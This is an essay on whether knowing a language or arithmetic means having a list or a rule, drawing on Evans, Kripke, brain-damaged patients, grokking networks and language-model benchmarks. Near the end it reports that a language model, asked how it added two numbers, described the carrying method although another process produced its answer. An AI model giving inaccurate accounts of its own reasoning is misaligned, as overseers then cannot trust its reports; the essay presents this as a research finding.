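All 100 entries in the table follow from the 21 axioms, so both theories give every sentence the same meaning. In learning theory, they would count as one concept. If an instance is a sentence paired with one of the 100 possible meanings, there are 10,000 instances, and the same 100 are correct under both theories.

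Evans describes knowledge of a word as a disposition, as Wright explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). A speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if, whenever she hears *a* joined to a predicate she tacitly knows, she judges correctly what would make the sentence true. If *F* means "bald", for example, she judges on hearing *Fa* that it is true if and only if John is bald. Evans defines knowledge of a predicate in the same way, with the roles of names and predicates exchanged.

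A speaker who has memorised the table makes all the same judgements, so both speakers would know the words equally well if a disposition were only a pattern of behaviour. But Evans uses "disposition" in what he calls a full-blooded sense, for an underlying state that causes the behaviour. The list speaker has 100 such states, one for each sentence, while the rule speaker has 20, one for each word. Two of the rule speaker's states combine to produce her understanding of any sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences.

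This puts the rule speaker between Quine's two categories, fitting rules and being guided by them. She may be unable to state a single axiom, so she is not guided by the axioms in his strict sense. But her behaviour does more than fit them, because a separate state for each word helps to cause it.

### Gaining, losing and revising words

Evans thought that a good enough account of a speaker's nervous system would settle which states she has. Until there is one, the best evidence is how her abilities change. He proposed looking at what she gains when she learns something and what she loses through forgetting, illness or injury. Thornton explains in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) that Martin Davies later added a third test, which looks at what changes when she revises a meaning.

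Davies needed the extra test to distinguish the theory with 21 axioms from one with 20. The shorter theory has no separate axiom for combining words, because each predicate's axiom states how that predicate combines with a name. For example, the axiom for *F* is that a name joined to *F* makes a true sentence if and only if the bearer of the name is bald. Davies asks in the title of his 1987 paper whether this 5% difference in the number of axioms can matter.

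If speakers' states match the three theories, a change in the language or in their memories affects them differently:

| Change | List of 100 | 20 axioms | 21 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eleventh name enters the language | 10 new entries | 1 new axiom | 1 new axiom |
| The speaker forgets one entry or axiom | 1 sentence lost | 10 sentences lost | 10 sentences lost, or all 100 |
| *a* turns out to stand for Jack, not John | 10 corrections | 1 correction | 1 correction |
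| All the sentences turn out to describe yesterday | 100 corrections | 10 corrections | 1 correction |

As the language grows, the list speaker has to add more entries for each new word, while the number of axioms the rule speaker has to add stays the same. With 1,000 names and 1,000 predicates, the list would have a million entries, while the rule speaker would need only 2,001 axioms. The next name would add another thousand entries to the list.

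The two speakers differ in the same way when they learn the original language. Ten well-chosen sentences can contain all ten names and all ten predicates. Someone who already knows which words are names and how sentences are built can work out the other 90 from the meanings of these ten. The list speaker understands only the ten she has learned. Like the elimination learner, the rule speaker goes beyond her examples because she assumes something about the class the target comes from.

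However, the way a speaker learned the language may show only that she once had a rule, not that she still has it. A child may work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition and later remember that it is 56. Similarly, a speaker could use the axioms to work out all 100 meanings, memorise them and then forget the axioms.

We can learn more about her present state from what she forgets. If the rule speaker forgets what *a* stands for, she loses ten sentences at once, all of them about John, and keeps the other 90. If she also forgets *F*, she loses 19 in total, because *Fa* contains both words. A list speaker could also lose ten sentences that share a word, but if she forgot ten at random, the probability of this would be about one in 870 billion. Brain damage sometimes has related selective effects, leaving patients with facts but not rules, or the reverse.

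For the revision test, suppose a teacher tells both speakers that *Fa* means that Jack is bald, not John. The list speaker corrects one entry, and her other nine entries for *a* are still about John. The rule speaker changes her axiom for *a*, which changes how she interprets all ten sentences containing it. The test distinguishes the speakers with 20 and 21 axioms only if the revision is to how words combine. If every sentence turns out to describe yesterday, the speaker with 21 axioms can correct the combining axiom once, while the speaker with 20 has to correct each predicate separately and could miss some.

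All three tests rely on changes that an observer could see, so they provide the kind of evidence Quine wanted. Adding an eleventh name changes the instance set, which was also the problem with testing the three-bit parity table on four-bit strings. But the language stays the same when a speaker forgets a word or is still learning the original 100 sentences, so a defender of the list cannot object that those two tests are about a different concept.

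### A list that behaves like a rule

Davies showed with an imaginary speaker that a list can pass the loss test. The speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which need two nutrients to survive. Suppose that each row holds the sentences with one name and each column those with one predicate, and that one nutrient flows along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to the first row fails, she forgets exactly the ten sentences containing the name *a*. An observer would think that she had lost one axiom, although she never had any.

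Davies's explanation is that the supply of nutrients is not sensitive to the information stored in the cells. A failure in the supply can destroy ten entries together, but the supply cannot transmit a correction from one entry to the others, so when this speaker learns that *Fa* is about Jack, only one cell changes. That is why Davies also looks at revision. Heal (1994) called Davies's development of Evans's idea the best account of tacit knowledge then available.

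Thornton asks why a similar trick could not work for revision. Suppose the grid had a device that, whenever she replaced John with Jack in one cell, made the same replacement throughout the row. Her list would then pass the revision test for names.

She might no longer have only a list. To make the right changes, the device must find the part of each stored meaning that comes from the name and change only that. The device and the row together do what an axiom for *a* would do, so it seems reasonable to count them as an axiom. If so, the difference between a list and a rule depends on whether the entries have a common source that controls them, not on whether 100 entries are written down somewhere.

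### Whether the rule speaker knows her rule

Even if a speaker's abilities change exactly as the axioms predict, she may not know the axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares her to a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations describe the cyclist's movements, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance.

Evans agreed that tacit knowledge is not knowledge in the ordinary sense, and gave an argument that Wright thinks is probably decisive. A rat that gets ill from a poisonous food avoids it from then on. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may also avoid it, but she may instead warn her family, feed it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up resistance, depending on her other beliefs and what she wants. The rat's state has only one effect, so describing it as a belief adds nothing.

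A speaker's state for the name *a* is like the rat's. It only helps her understand sentences containing *a*. She cannot combine it with a desire to do something else, or draw conclusions from it about other subjects. Evans calls such a state "inferentially insulated" from the rest of her thoughts.

By this standard, the entries in the list are better candidates for knowledge than the axioms. Wright points out that someone who knows what a whole sentence means can show it in many ways, including lying, agreeing and staying silent. Both speakers know the meanings of all 100 sentences in this ordinary sense. The rule speaker also has states that correspond to words, but those are not ordinary knowledge unless she becomes aware of the axioms. If she does, she can use them for many purposes, and they can guide her in Quine's strict sense. The clerk who flags strings with an odd number of ones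 is already in that position, because she can state her rule.

Wright also questions why Evans's account uses axioms about meaning if its aim is to describe the causes of a speaker's behaviour. A theorist could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a note that a single state of the brain is involved in understanding all ten sentences with *a*. The list and the note would predict the same pattern of losses as the axioms. Alexander Miller replies, in Thornton's summary, that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if yielding the right meanings is one of the conditions it must satisfy.

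Wright also notices that Evans assigns 20 states to a speaker who is supposed to know 21 axioms. Someone with the right dispositions for all the names and predicates can understand every sentence, so no further disposition corresponds to the combining axiom. Without that axiom, however, the theory could not derive the meaning of any sentence. Evans's 20 states seem to match the theory with 20 axioms more closely.

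Wright also objects that the definitions are circular, since Evans explains knowledge of a name in terms of knowledge of predicates, and knowledge of a predicate in terms of knowledge of names. Wright admits that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words. Still, an account of a disposition should specify when the disposition will manifest, and we can work that out from Evans's definitions only if we already understand what it is to know the other words.

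Wright's alternative is to treat a theory of meaning as a kind of computer program. To explain how pigeons find their way home from unfamiliar places, we could devise a program that turns what a pigeon senses into a direction to fly, then investigate how its nervous system carries the program out. Nobody would conclude that the pigeon knows the program. On this approach, each axiom need not correspond to a single state. Wright admits that someone would still have to explain what it means for a brain to embody information.

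Thornton goes further and denies that tacit knowledge is knowledge at all, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. This seems right about the word "knowledge", at least for a speaker who cannot state the axioms. But the two speakers still differ, even under Wright's alternative description, because his note about a shared brain state would be true of the rule speaker and false of an ordinary list speaker.

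### The phrase book

Evans's tests could show whether a particular speaker has a list or a rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argue that no real speaker has only a list. They contrast learning a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. A learner can memorise any part of the book without the rest, so she might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

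Native speakers are never like this. Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this feature systematicity, and explain it by the structure of sentences. If "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, and "loves" can join any two such phrases, then a speaker who knows these few things can produce "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were instead a single unit, like a word, we would have no reason to expect a speaker who understood one to understand another.

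This argument doesn't require an infinite language. An older argument relied on productivity, the ability in principle to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Its critics could reply that nobody ever understands more than finitely many. Fodor and Pylyshyn still defend productivity as an idealisation, partly because it prevents theorists from explaining an ability as a stored table of every input and its output. (The philosopher Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine works this way.) They consider such a table an inappropriate trick, and unreasonable in practice even for finite tasks if they require enough memory.

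They accept, however, that the phrase book is a good model of learning vocabulary. A person can learn what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. Idioms are similar, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". Evans's rule speaker also has to memorise what her ten names and ten predicates mean, one at a time. With the rule, those 20 words cover the same 100 sentences that she would otherwise have to memorise.

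Systematicity is not enough to show that a particular speaker has a rule. Someone who has memorised the entire phrase book can say both that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John, and her abilities have no gaps. The argument from systematicity is stronger when applied to speakers in general. If they all learned from phrase books, many would know some sentences but not their counterparts, especially while still learning. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if nobody had such gaps. The argument is therefore good evidence that people do not learn languages as lists, but it leaves open what we should say about someone who has memorised the whole phrase book.

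Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument from language to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations behind these thoughts must also share parts. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, a system of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that this assumes connectionists don't use structured representations, although many had already tried to build them into networks.

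*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this reply leaves for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building a network that operates on sentence-like representations, they have shown how a brain might implement Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory rather than offered an alternative to it. Whether a network is an implementation or an alternative matters less for the difference between lists and rules, because a network in which the same components contribute to many sentences, so that changes to a word's meaning spread to all of them, is not a list in either case.

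### Addition and quaddition

Evidence that someone has a rule may leave it unclear which rule she has. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke develops an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules that seems to show there is no fact about which rule she has. Philosophers often attribute the argument to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", because it may not be quite the view of either man.

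Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines quus as the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. If she meant quus and wants to keep using the word in the same way, she should answer 5. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. Even if she has done all of them correctly, her answers fit quus as well as plus.

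The no-free-lunch argument also pairs functions that agree on every example so far, but there the learner lacks the evidence to identify the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke's sceptic allows the speaker perfect memory and complete access to the facts about her own mind and behaviour. If she still cannot find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, the sceptic concludes that none exists. Most commentators therefore take the problem to be about what meaning consists in, although Hannah Ginsborg reads it as a problem about knowledge.

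She might reply that she was following a general instruction for adding, not just continuing a list of answers. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by the words of the instruction. The parity rule has the same problem. Someone who has applied "an odd number of ones" only to strings of up to twenty bits may have used "odd" in a sense that matches the usual one up to twenty but differs at 21.

### The dispositional reply

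A more promising reply is that she meant plus because, even before the question came up, she was disposed to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57. She would not have had that disposition if she had meant quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections: dispositions are finite, people make systematic errors, and meaning is normative.

Some numbers are so long that nobody could read them in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus for every pair of numbers she is disposed to add, and to give 5 for all other pairs. Her dispositions fit this new function as well as they fit plus.

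A defender could appeal to what she would answer with more time and memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat knowledge of addition this way, separating what a person knows from the resources she has for using it. They observe that speakers often do better with pencil and paper, which suggests that they know more than they can manage unaided. But it is hard to say which changes to a person would only add resources. If her brain were enlarged and she then answered 5 to some enormous sum, the change might have introduced an error, or it might have revealed that she had meant quus. We seem to need to know what she meant before we can tell which.

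The view that a speaker means whatever function her answers follow has trouble with errors, even when the numbers are small. A pupil who always forgets to carry answers 115 to 68 + 57. On this view, she means a function for which 115 is correct, so she has made no mistake. We would normally say that she means plus and adds badly. A defender of the view has to separate the dispositions that determine her meaning from those that produce errors, without assuming that she means plus.

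Kripke's other objection is that a disposition determines what she will answer, whereas meaning plus determines what she should answer. He calls the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive". Some philosophers think that meaning a word in a certain way creates an obligation to use it accordingly, while others accept only that some uses are correct and others are not. Most agree that whatever makes it true that she means plus must distinguish plus from quus. The objection from finite dispositions relies only on this, so it seems harder to avoid.

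Kripke finds the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf, he offers a "sceptical solution". It accepts that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded, but tries to show that we can still properly talk about what people mean.

### What the sceptic leaves alone

The sceptic needs an instance on which two functions disagree and which the speaker's answers and dispositions have not settled. A complete table for a finite instance set leaves no such instance. If X contains only the 3,249 sums of numbers below 57, plus and quus are the same concept, and someone who has memorised every answer has the whole concept. The same is true of the eight-line parity table and of Evans's 100 sentences.

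A person with a rule is more open to the sceptic's challenge than a person with a table, because she takes her rule to settle cases she has never considered. The clerk thinks that "an odd number of ones" already fixes the answer for a string of a million bits. The sceptic denies that any fact about her makes this her rule, rather than one that gives different answers on long strings. The person with the table avoids the problem only because her table has no answers for such strings.

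The sceptic can still ask even her what she means by "yes", or whether her entry for 001 will call for the same answer tomorrow as it does today. But these doubts apply to anyone who uses words or symbols, including the clerk, so they do not make the rule more secure than the table.

The sceptic's argument also does not undermine Evans's distinction. If a speaker loses exactly ten sentences when she forgets one word, and correcting one sentence changes her understanding of nine others, she has something the ordinary list speaker lacks. She would have it even if nothing determined how her words apply to people and objects she will never encounter.

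## Facts without rules in patients and neural networks

Evans proposed that we can tell whether a speaker knew a list or a rule by what she loses when she forgets. Illness and injury sometimes make this test possible in real people. Arithmetic suits the test well because most adults know the small multiplication table by heart and also know how to work out its entries. The table for the numbers 0 to 9 has only 100 entries, so someone could know all of one-digit multiplication as a list.

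*Dissociations in numerical abilities revealed by progressive cognitive decline* (Cappelletti, Kopelman and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes between number facts, which people learn by rote; procedures, such as carrying; and conceptual knowledge, which is an understanding of the operations and the laws that hold for them. By these laws, for example, 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3, and 23 × 35 equals 20 × 35 plus 3 × 35. A person who has lost a fact can use such laws to rebuild it.

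### Patients who lost the table

*Concepts and Facts in Calculation* (Hittmair-Delazer, Semenza and Denes, 1994) describes a patient, BE, who could no longer recall the answers to one-digit multiplications and divisions. He still had a wide range of more complex ideas about arithmetic, and he used them to work out the right answers.

The researchers then retrained him over several weeks. Practising one fact improved his recall of that fact but helped little with the others. Even 3 × 6 did not fully benefit from practice on 6 × 3, which suggested to Hittmair-Delazer and colleagues that memory stores each fact separately. By Evans's tests, the relearned facts behaved like entries in a list. But this finding concerns how BE stored his answers, not what he could work out, since anyone who knows that the order of the factors doesn't matter can get from 6 × 3 to 3 × 6 in one step.

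Cappelletti and colleagues followed another patient, IH, from October 1997 to August 2000. He was a former banker in his sixties with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of words and things. He could not name any of 15 real objects, yet he could still use money and tell the time. At first he recalled most of the multiplication table, and for 7% of one-digit problems he used a method of his own, which always gave him the right answer. For 8 × 6, for example, he doubled the 6 and added up four twelves. By the winter of 1998–99 he was using this method for 37% of the problems, and he got 31% of those wrong.

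For longer multiplications, IH gave up the method he had learned at school, even when the researchers encouraged him to use it. To multiply 23 by 35 he wrote down 350 twice, worked out 3 × 35 = 105, and added the three numbers to get 805. For 19 × 17 he took 17 away from 20 × 17.

IH developed these methods without help and used them only where they were valid. For example, he never tried the doubling method on an addition or subtraction. Cappelletti and colleagues conclude that he understood the principles behind the operations, and it is hard to see how else he could have invented methods that work. But his understanding may have had gaps. In the second period of testing, he got 21 of 35 problems involving multiplication by 0 or 1 wrong. The researchers treat multiplying by 0 and by 1 as separate rules that he had lost, but someone who understands 4 × 1 as "four, once" hardly needs a rule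 to solve it.

His understanding also did not make him accurate. His score on long multiplications fell from 69% to 48% over the first two and a half years, while comparable healthy people scored 95%. Anyone who rebuilds each answer from principles has more steps where they can make a mistake.

*Compensating arithmetic ability with derived fact strategies in Broca's aphasia* (Puvanendran, Dowker and Demeyere) compares RR, a patient with aphasia and a severely impaired working memory, with 16 matched healthy controls on problems that a person can shorten by deriving one answer from another. RR was less accurate than the controls only in multiplication. He was as quick as they were at addition and subtraction when he could use such a shortcut, but significantly slower at addition when he could not.

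### A table without arithmetic

In 1997 Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke described the opposite pattern in "Arithmetic facts without meaning". Their patient still knew memorised tables but had lost the understanding of arithmetic that BE and IH used in place of their lost tables. Cappelletti and colleagues cite the case as an example of impaired conceptual knowledge with preserved facts.

This patient is one of the closest medical cases to the person with the memorised table. An examiner who asked only for entries in the table would have found little wrong. The deficit appears when a question requires something not in the table, such as a way to work out a forgotten answer from a remembered one.

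Dementia sometimes produces a related pattern. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a systematic review, mentions a study in which patients with Alzheimer's disease kept their multiplication facts but had trouble retrieving arithmetical rules. In another study, patients had trouble recalling facts but could still choose a suitable strategy for each problem. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes research on early Alzheimer's disease that looked at facts, procedures and the sense of how large numbers are. The research found that none of these abilities was a prerequisite for the others.

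### What single patients can establish

Delazer and Benke's patient kept facts but lost concepts, the reverse of BE. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation. BE's case alone could be explained by facts being more fragile than concepts, so that any damage destroys them first, but the second patient rules this out. One well-documented patient on each side is enough to show that neither ability always needs the other.

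Single cases cannot show how common either pattern is. Cappelletti and colleagues note that patients with number problems do not routinely invent methods as IH did. Conclusions from a case also depend on what was tested. They mention another patient, BBO, who struggled even with 2 × 3. Nobody had separately tested whether BBO still understood multiplication, so that case cannot show that one ability can be lost without the other.

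Arithmetic operations also don't divide neatly into those people remember and those they calculate. An influential theory held that people recall products as verbal facts but work out subtractions by manipulating quantities. Researchers later found one patient who had trouble with subtraction even though he could handle quantities normally, and another who could subtract and multiply but not add.

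The patients all learned arithmetic before they fell ill. Those who remember a table without understanding it may have understood it when they learned it, so these cases do not show whether a person can learn a table without ever understanding the rule behind it. To find out, researchers have to control the learning.

### Drill and rule in healthy adults

Delazer, Ischebeck and colleagues (2005), in *Learning by strategies and learning by drill*, taught 16 healthy adults two invented operations with similar recipes. One subtracts the first number from the second, adds one, and then adds the second number again, so 4 and 15 give 27. Each participant learned one operation from its recipe and the other by drill, memorising the answers without being told how to compute them. The operation learned by drill varied between participants. They practised six problems for each operation, 90 times each,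 over five days.

A test then mixed the practised problems with new ones:

| | Learned from the recipe | Learned by drill |
|---|---|---|
| Practised problems correct | 95.8% | 76.0% |
| New problems correct | 77.6% | 15.1% |
| Time on practised problems | 2.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Time on new problems | 6.7 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

With the recipe, participants took more than twice as long to answer new problems as practised ones, presumably because they had to calculate. With the drilled operation they answered new problems as fast as old ones, and Delazer and colleagues infer that they were guessing. But some may have noticed a pattern, because the answers to the practised problems lay between 18 and 35, and blind guesses in that range would be right only about 6% of the time. The scores also varied so much that a few participants must have done much better than 15%.

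By the last day, participants said that they answered 78% of the problems in the recipe condition from memory and used the recipe for only 12%. So people who knew the rule also relied mostly on memory for practised problems, but unlike the drilled learners, they could use the rule when they hadn't memorised an answer. Brain scans of nine participants still showed somewhat different activity for the two kinds of practised problem, so the way they learned an answer may have affected how they recalled it.

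### A network that fills in a table

An experimenter can control what an artificial neural network sees more strictly than what a person has learned, and can also inspect the network's internal workings afterwards. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where every answer is the remainder after division by 97. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They saw some of the cells of a table and had to fill in the rest.

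In the best-known run, a network learned division from half of the table. In under 1,000 steps it got nearly all of its training examples right, but it did no better than chance on the other half. Its accuracy on that other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and approached 100% only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking".

The networks did not succeed on every table. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised their examples but never filled in the missing cells correctly within the training time allowed, even when they had seen 95% of the table. Power and colleagues comment that the data are "effectively random" to such a network. Unlike a table of coin tosses, this one has a very short rule, but the networks did not find it.

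The network's answers on new cells show that it no longer relied only on memorised cells, but not what it did instead. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network did when it learned addition modulo 113. They used a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, about 3,831 pairs, and tested it on the remaining 8,938. It soon got every training pair right while doing badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

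### Adding by turning

The method it had learned treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. Adding 100 and 50 means turning through 100 positions and then another 50. That makes 150 positions, which is one full turn and 37 more, so the answer is 37.

The network carries this out with trigonometry. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same for b. It then combines them using the identity

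cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Finally, it scores each possible answer c from 0 to 112 by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is the right answer.

One frequency is not enough in practice, because it scores some wrong answers almost as highly as the right one. With k = 14, the right answer gets 1 and an answer that is too large by 8 gets 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and that wrong answer gets only about 1.4, because two of the other four frequencies give it a negative score.

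This is a rule in the sense used here, since a few lines describe it and it computes all 12,769 answers. But the dimensions of the whole network imply more than 200,000 adjustable numbers, many more than the table has entries, so how much a learner stores can be a poor guide to whether it has found a rule.

### How the researchers told the table from the rule

Nanda and colleagues had evidence beyond the network's success on unseen pairs. They found the wave patterns throughout its weights and in its activity. When they replaced its scores for the possible answers with a weighted sum of just the five cosines, its loss on the unseen pairs, a measure of error that also penalises a lack of confidence, fell to about a fifth of its previous value. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others instead.

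Removing part of a system tests whether that part helps cause its behaviour, which is the kind of evidence Evans wanted from the study of a speaker's nervous system. A pattern in a network's weights could be a by-product that plays no part in producing its answers. If the answers fail when an experimenter deletes the pattern, then the pattern was helping to produce them.

The same technique let them follow the two methods during training. They repeatedly measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how well it did without them. Training had three phases. The network first memorised its examples. It then gradually built the trigonometric method while the memorised answers remained. In the last phase, the memorised answers disappeared because of weight decay, a setting that constantly shrinks the network's weights unless the training examples keep them large.

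Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped suddenly in this last phase, after the network had already learned the general method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then the memorised answers had acted as noise that spoiled the method's output on new pairs. For some time, then, a test on new pairs would have suggested that the network had no rule, although it had already learned most of one.

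The opposite mistake is possible with the training pairs. The network answered all 3,831 correctly both early in training, when it had memorised them, and at the end, when it computed the answers. Philosophers have had to imagine two speakers who always give the same answers but arrive at them differently. This network matched each speaker in turn, at least on the training pairs.

### What later work found

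*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the change as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one method. The paper separates the trigonometric contribution to the network's output from the rest, assuming that no third kind of circuit matters much. The general, trigonometric method probably wins because it doesn't grow with the number of examples, as a stored table does, so a penalty on large weights affects it less.

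The long delay turned out not to be essential. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to a mismatch between how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the weights. They could produce the delay on image and language tasks, where it does not usually occur, and remove it from tasks like modular arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in much simpler statistical methods, including linear regression. Since the phenomenon also appears there, it gives little support to reading the sudden jump as a moment of insight.

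Networks that fill in the same table can also use different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports earlier research in which some networks used the clock method and others used an alternative called "pizza". A single network could run more than one method in parallel. We can therefore know that a learner has a rule for the whole table without knowing which rule it is.

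*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 turns each number into an exponent and then adds the exponents on a clock. This works because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so a network can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For instance, 9 is 3² and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 113. Researchers had suspected a different, messier method because networks that had learned multiplication showed a confusing mixture of nearly all the frequencies. The mixture reduces to a few clear frequencies when the analysis uses waves that run over the exponents instead of the numbers themselves.

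Power and colleagues had already pointed out why this should be possible. Since the symbols mean nothing to the network, multiplication modulo 113 without zero is the same task as addition modulo 112 with the symbols renamed. Someone who looks inside a learner and finds only a table may have missed a rule that is simple only in a language she has not tried. Parity, for example, has no short description in a language of conjunctions joined by "or", and the multiplying network had no simple description in terms of the usual waves.

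Even a network that has learned the rule can apply it only within its own instance set. It has symbols for only 113 numbers, so it cannot compute 60 + 60 modulo 127. Its rule covers exactly the same cases as a complete table would, unlike the clerk's parity rule, which also works on longer strings.

### Addition in a language model

Large language models learn arithmetic from text. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers simple questions, including 36 + 59. The study found two processes running in parallel. One estimates the sum, here at about 92. The other handles only the last digits and has stored that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5.

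A rough estimate of a sum and its last digit can together determine the answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the last digit is 5 and the estimate places the sum somewhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95. This method requires storing results for only 100 pairs of last digits, rather than for all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

The model combines a small table with a procedure, so it does more than look up its answers. The usual school method is also a hybrid, though its procedure is different. A child memorises the sums of single digits and then applies a procedure for carrying, much as an English speaker memorises "went" but forms "walked" by rule.

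When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, though, the model's output described the school method, in which a 1 is carried from the units to the tens. In Quine's terms, this rule fitted the model's answers but did not guide them, because another process had produced them. A system's correct statement of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the system uses it. IH, by contrast, could hardly define any words but visibly worked through valid steps.

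### How many right answers are enough

Teachers ask a few well-chosen questions and conclude from the answers that a pupil has grasped an idea. In "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan ask when this inference is justified.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts from the ways people misunderstand a concept, each of which gives wrong answers on some instances. A set of questions is good evidence of understanding if nobody with any of the usual human misunderstandings could get them all right, and the paper calls a smallest such set a keystone set. Exams work on people because the number of likely misunderstandings is limited, so a short exam can catch them all. If a language model can go wrong in ways that no person does, it may pass the same exam without having the concept. The paper calls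 this a potemkin, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

The idea fits easily into learning theory if we treat the possible misunderstandings as a concept class. Suppose a pupil has learned either parity on three-bit strings or "the first bit is 1". Asking her about 001 settles which. If she might have learned any of the 256 concepts on these strings, we have to ask about all eight strings. A finite set of right answers is evidence for a concept only relative to the alternatives we take seriously.

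Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to sort examples, produce new ones or edit them to fit the concept. One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Models have improved greatly since, so these failures should not be taken to describe current ones, but the argument about evidence does not depend on how often models fail.

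It also applies to people whose minds have changed in unusual ways. BE shows that someone can remember 6 × 3 without remembering 3 × 6, and Delazer and Benke's patient shows that someone can recite the tables without knowing even roughly what multiplying is. Most teachers would assume that neither happens in pupils.

### Tests on which stored answers should not help

New questions are an obvious safeguard against memorised answers, but it is hard to be sure that a question is new to a language model. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an early version of ChatGPT did surprisingly well on every benchmark published before its release and much worse on every one published later. This is probably because its training data contained some of the earlier test material.

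Counting right answers cannot show whether a language model has memorised its training text. Exact memorisation, one such measure, counts how often a model correctly predicts the next word in that text. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this is just accuracy, because a model can also predict a word by having learned a general pattern. They prefer Feldman's comparison between models trained with and without a given example, but it requires access to the training process, which outsiders rarely have.

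Another approach is to build tests from unfamiliar problems and keep some of them secret. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and the rules by acting. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored below 1%, according to the foundation's paper "ARC-AGI-3". By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

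If the environments were new to the model, these scores are strong evidence against the simplest kind of lookup table. The model could not have stored solutions to games it had never encountered, so it must have used what it observed to choose its next actions. Neither the table learner nor Delazer's drilled participants could do this with a new problem.

If a system solves all 100 tasks drawn independently from the same source, the reasoning behind the PAC bounds lets us be 95% confident that it will fail on at most 3% of further tasks from that source. This doesn't apply to tasks from other sources, and it assumes that nobody adjusted the system to suit the tasks after seeing them.

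The gap between 70.3% and 100% shows that a score depends on the setup as well as the model. BE and IH also did better with time and paper than they would have in a quick oral test, and few people would attribute their understanding of arithmetic to the paper. But if a setup supplies part of the strategy, the score overstates what the model would work out alone, and if a standard setup hinders the model, the lower score understates it. We can't tell from the two scores which of these happened.

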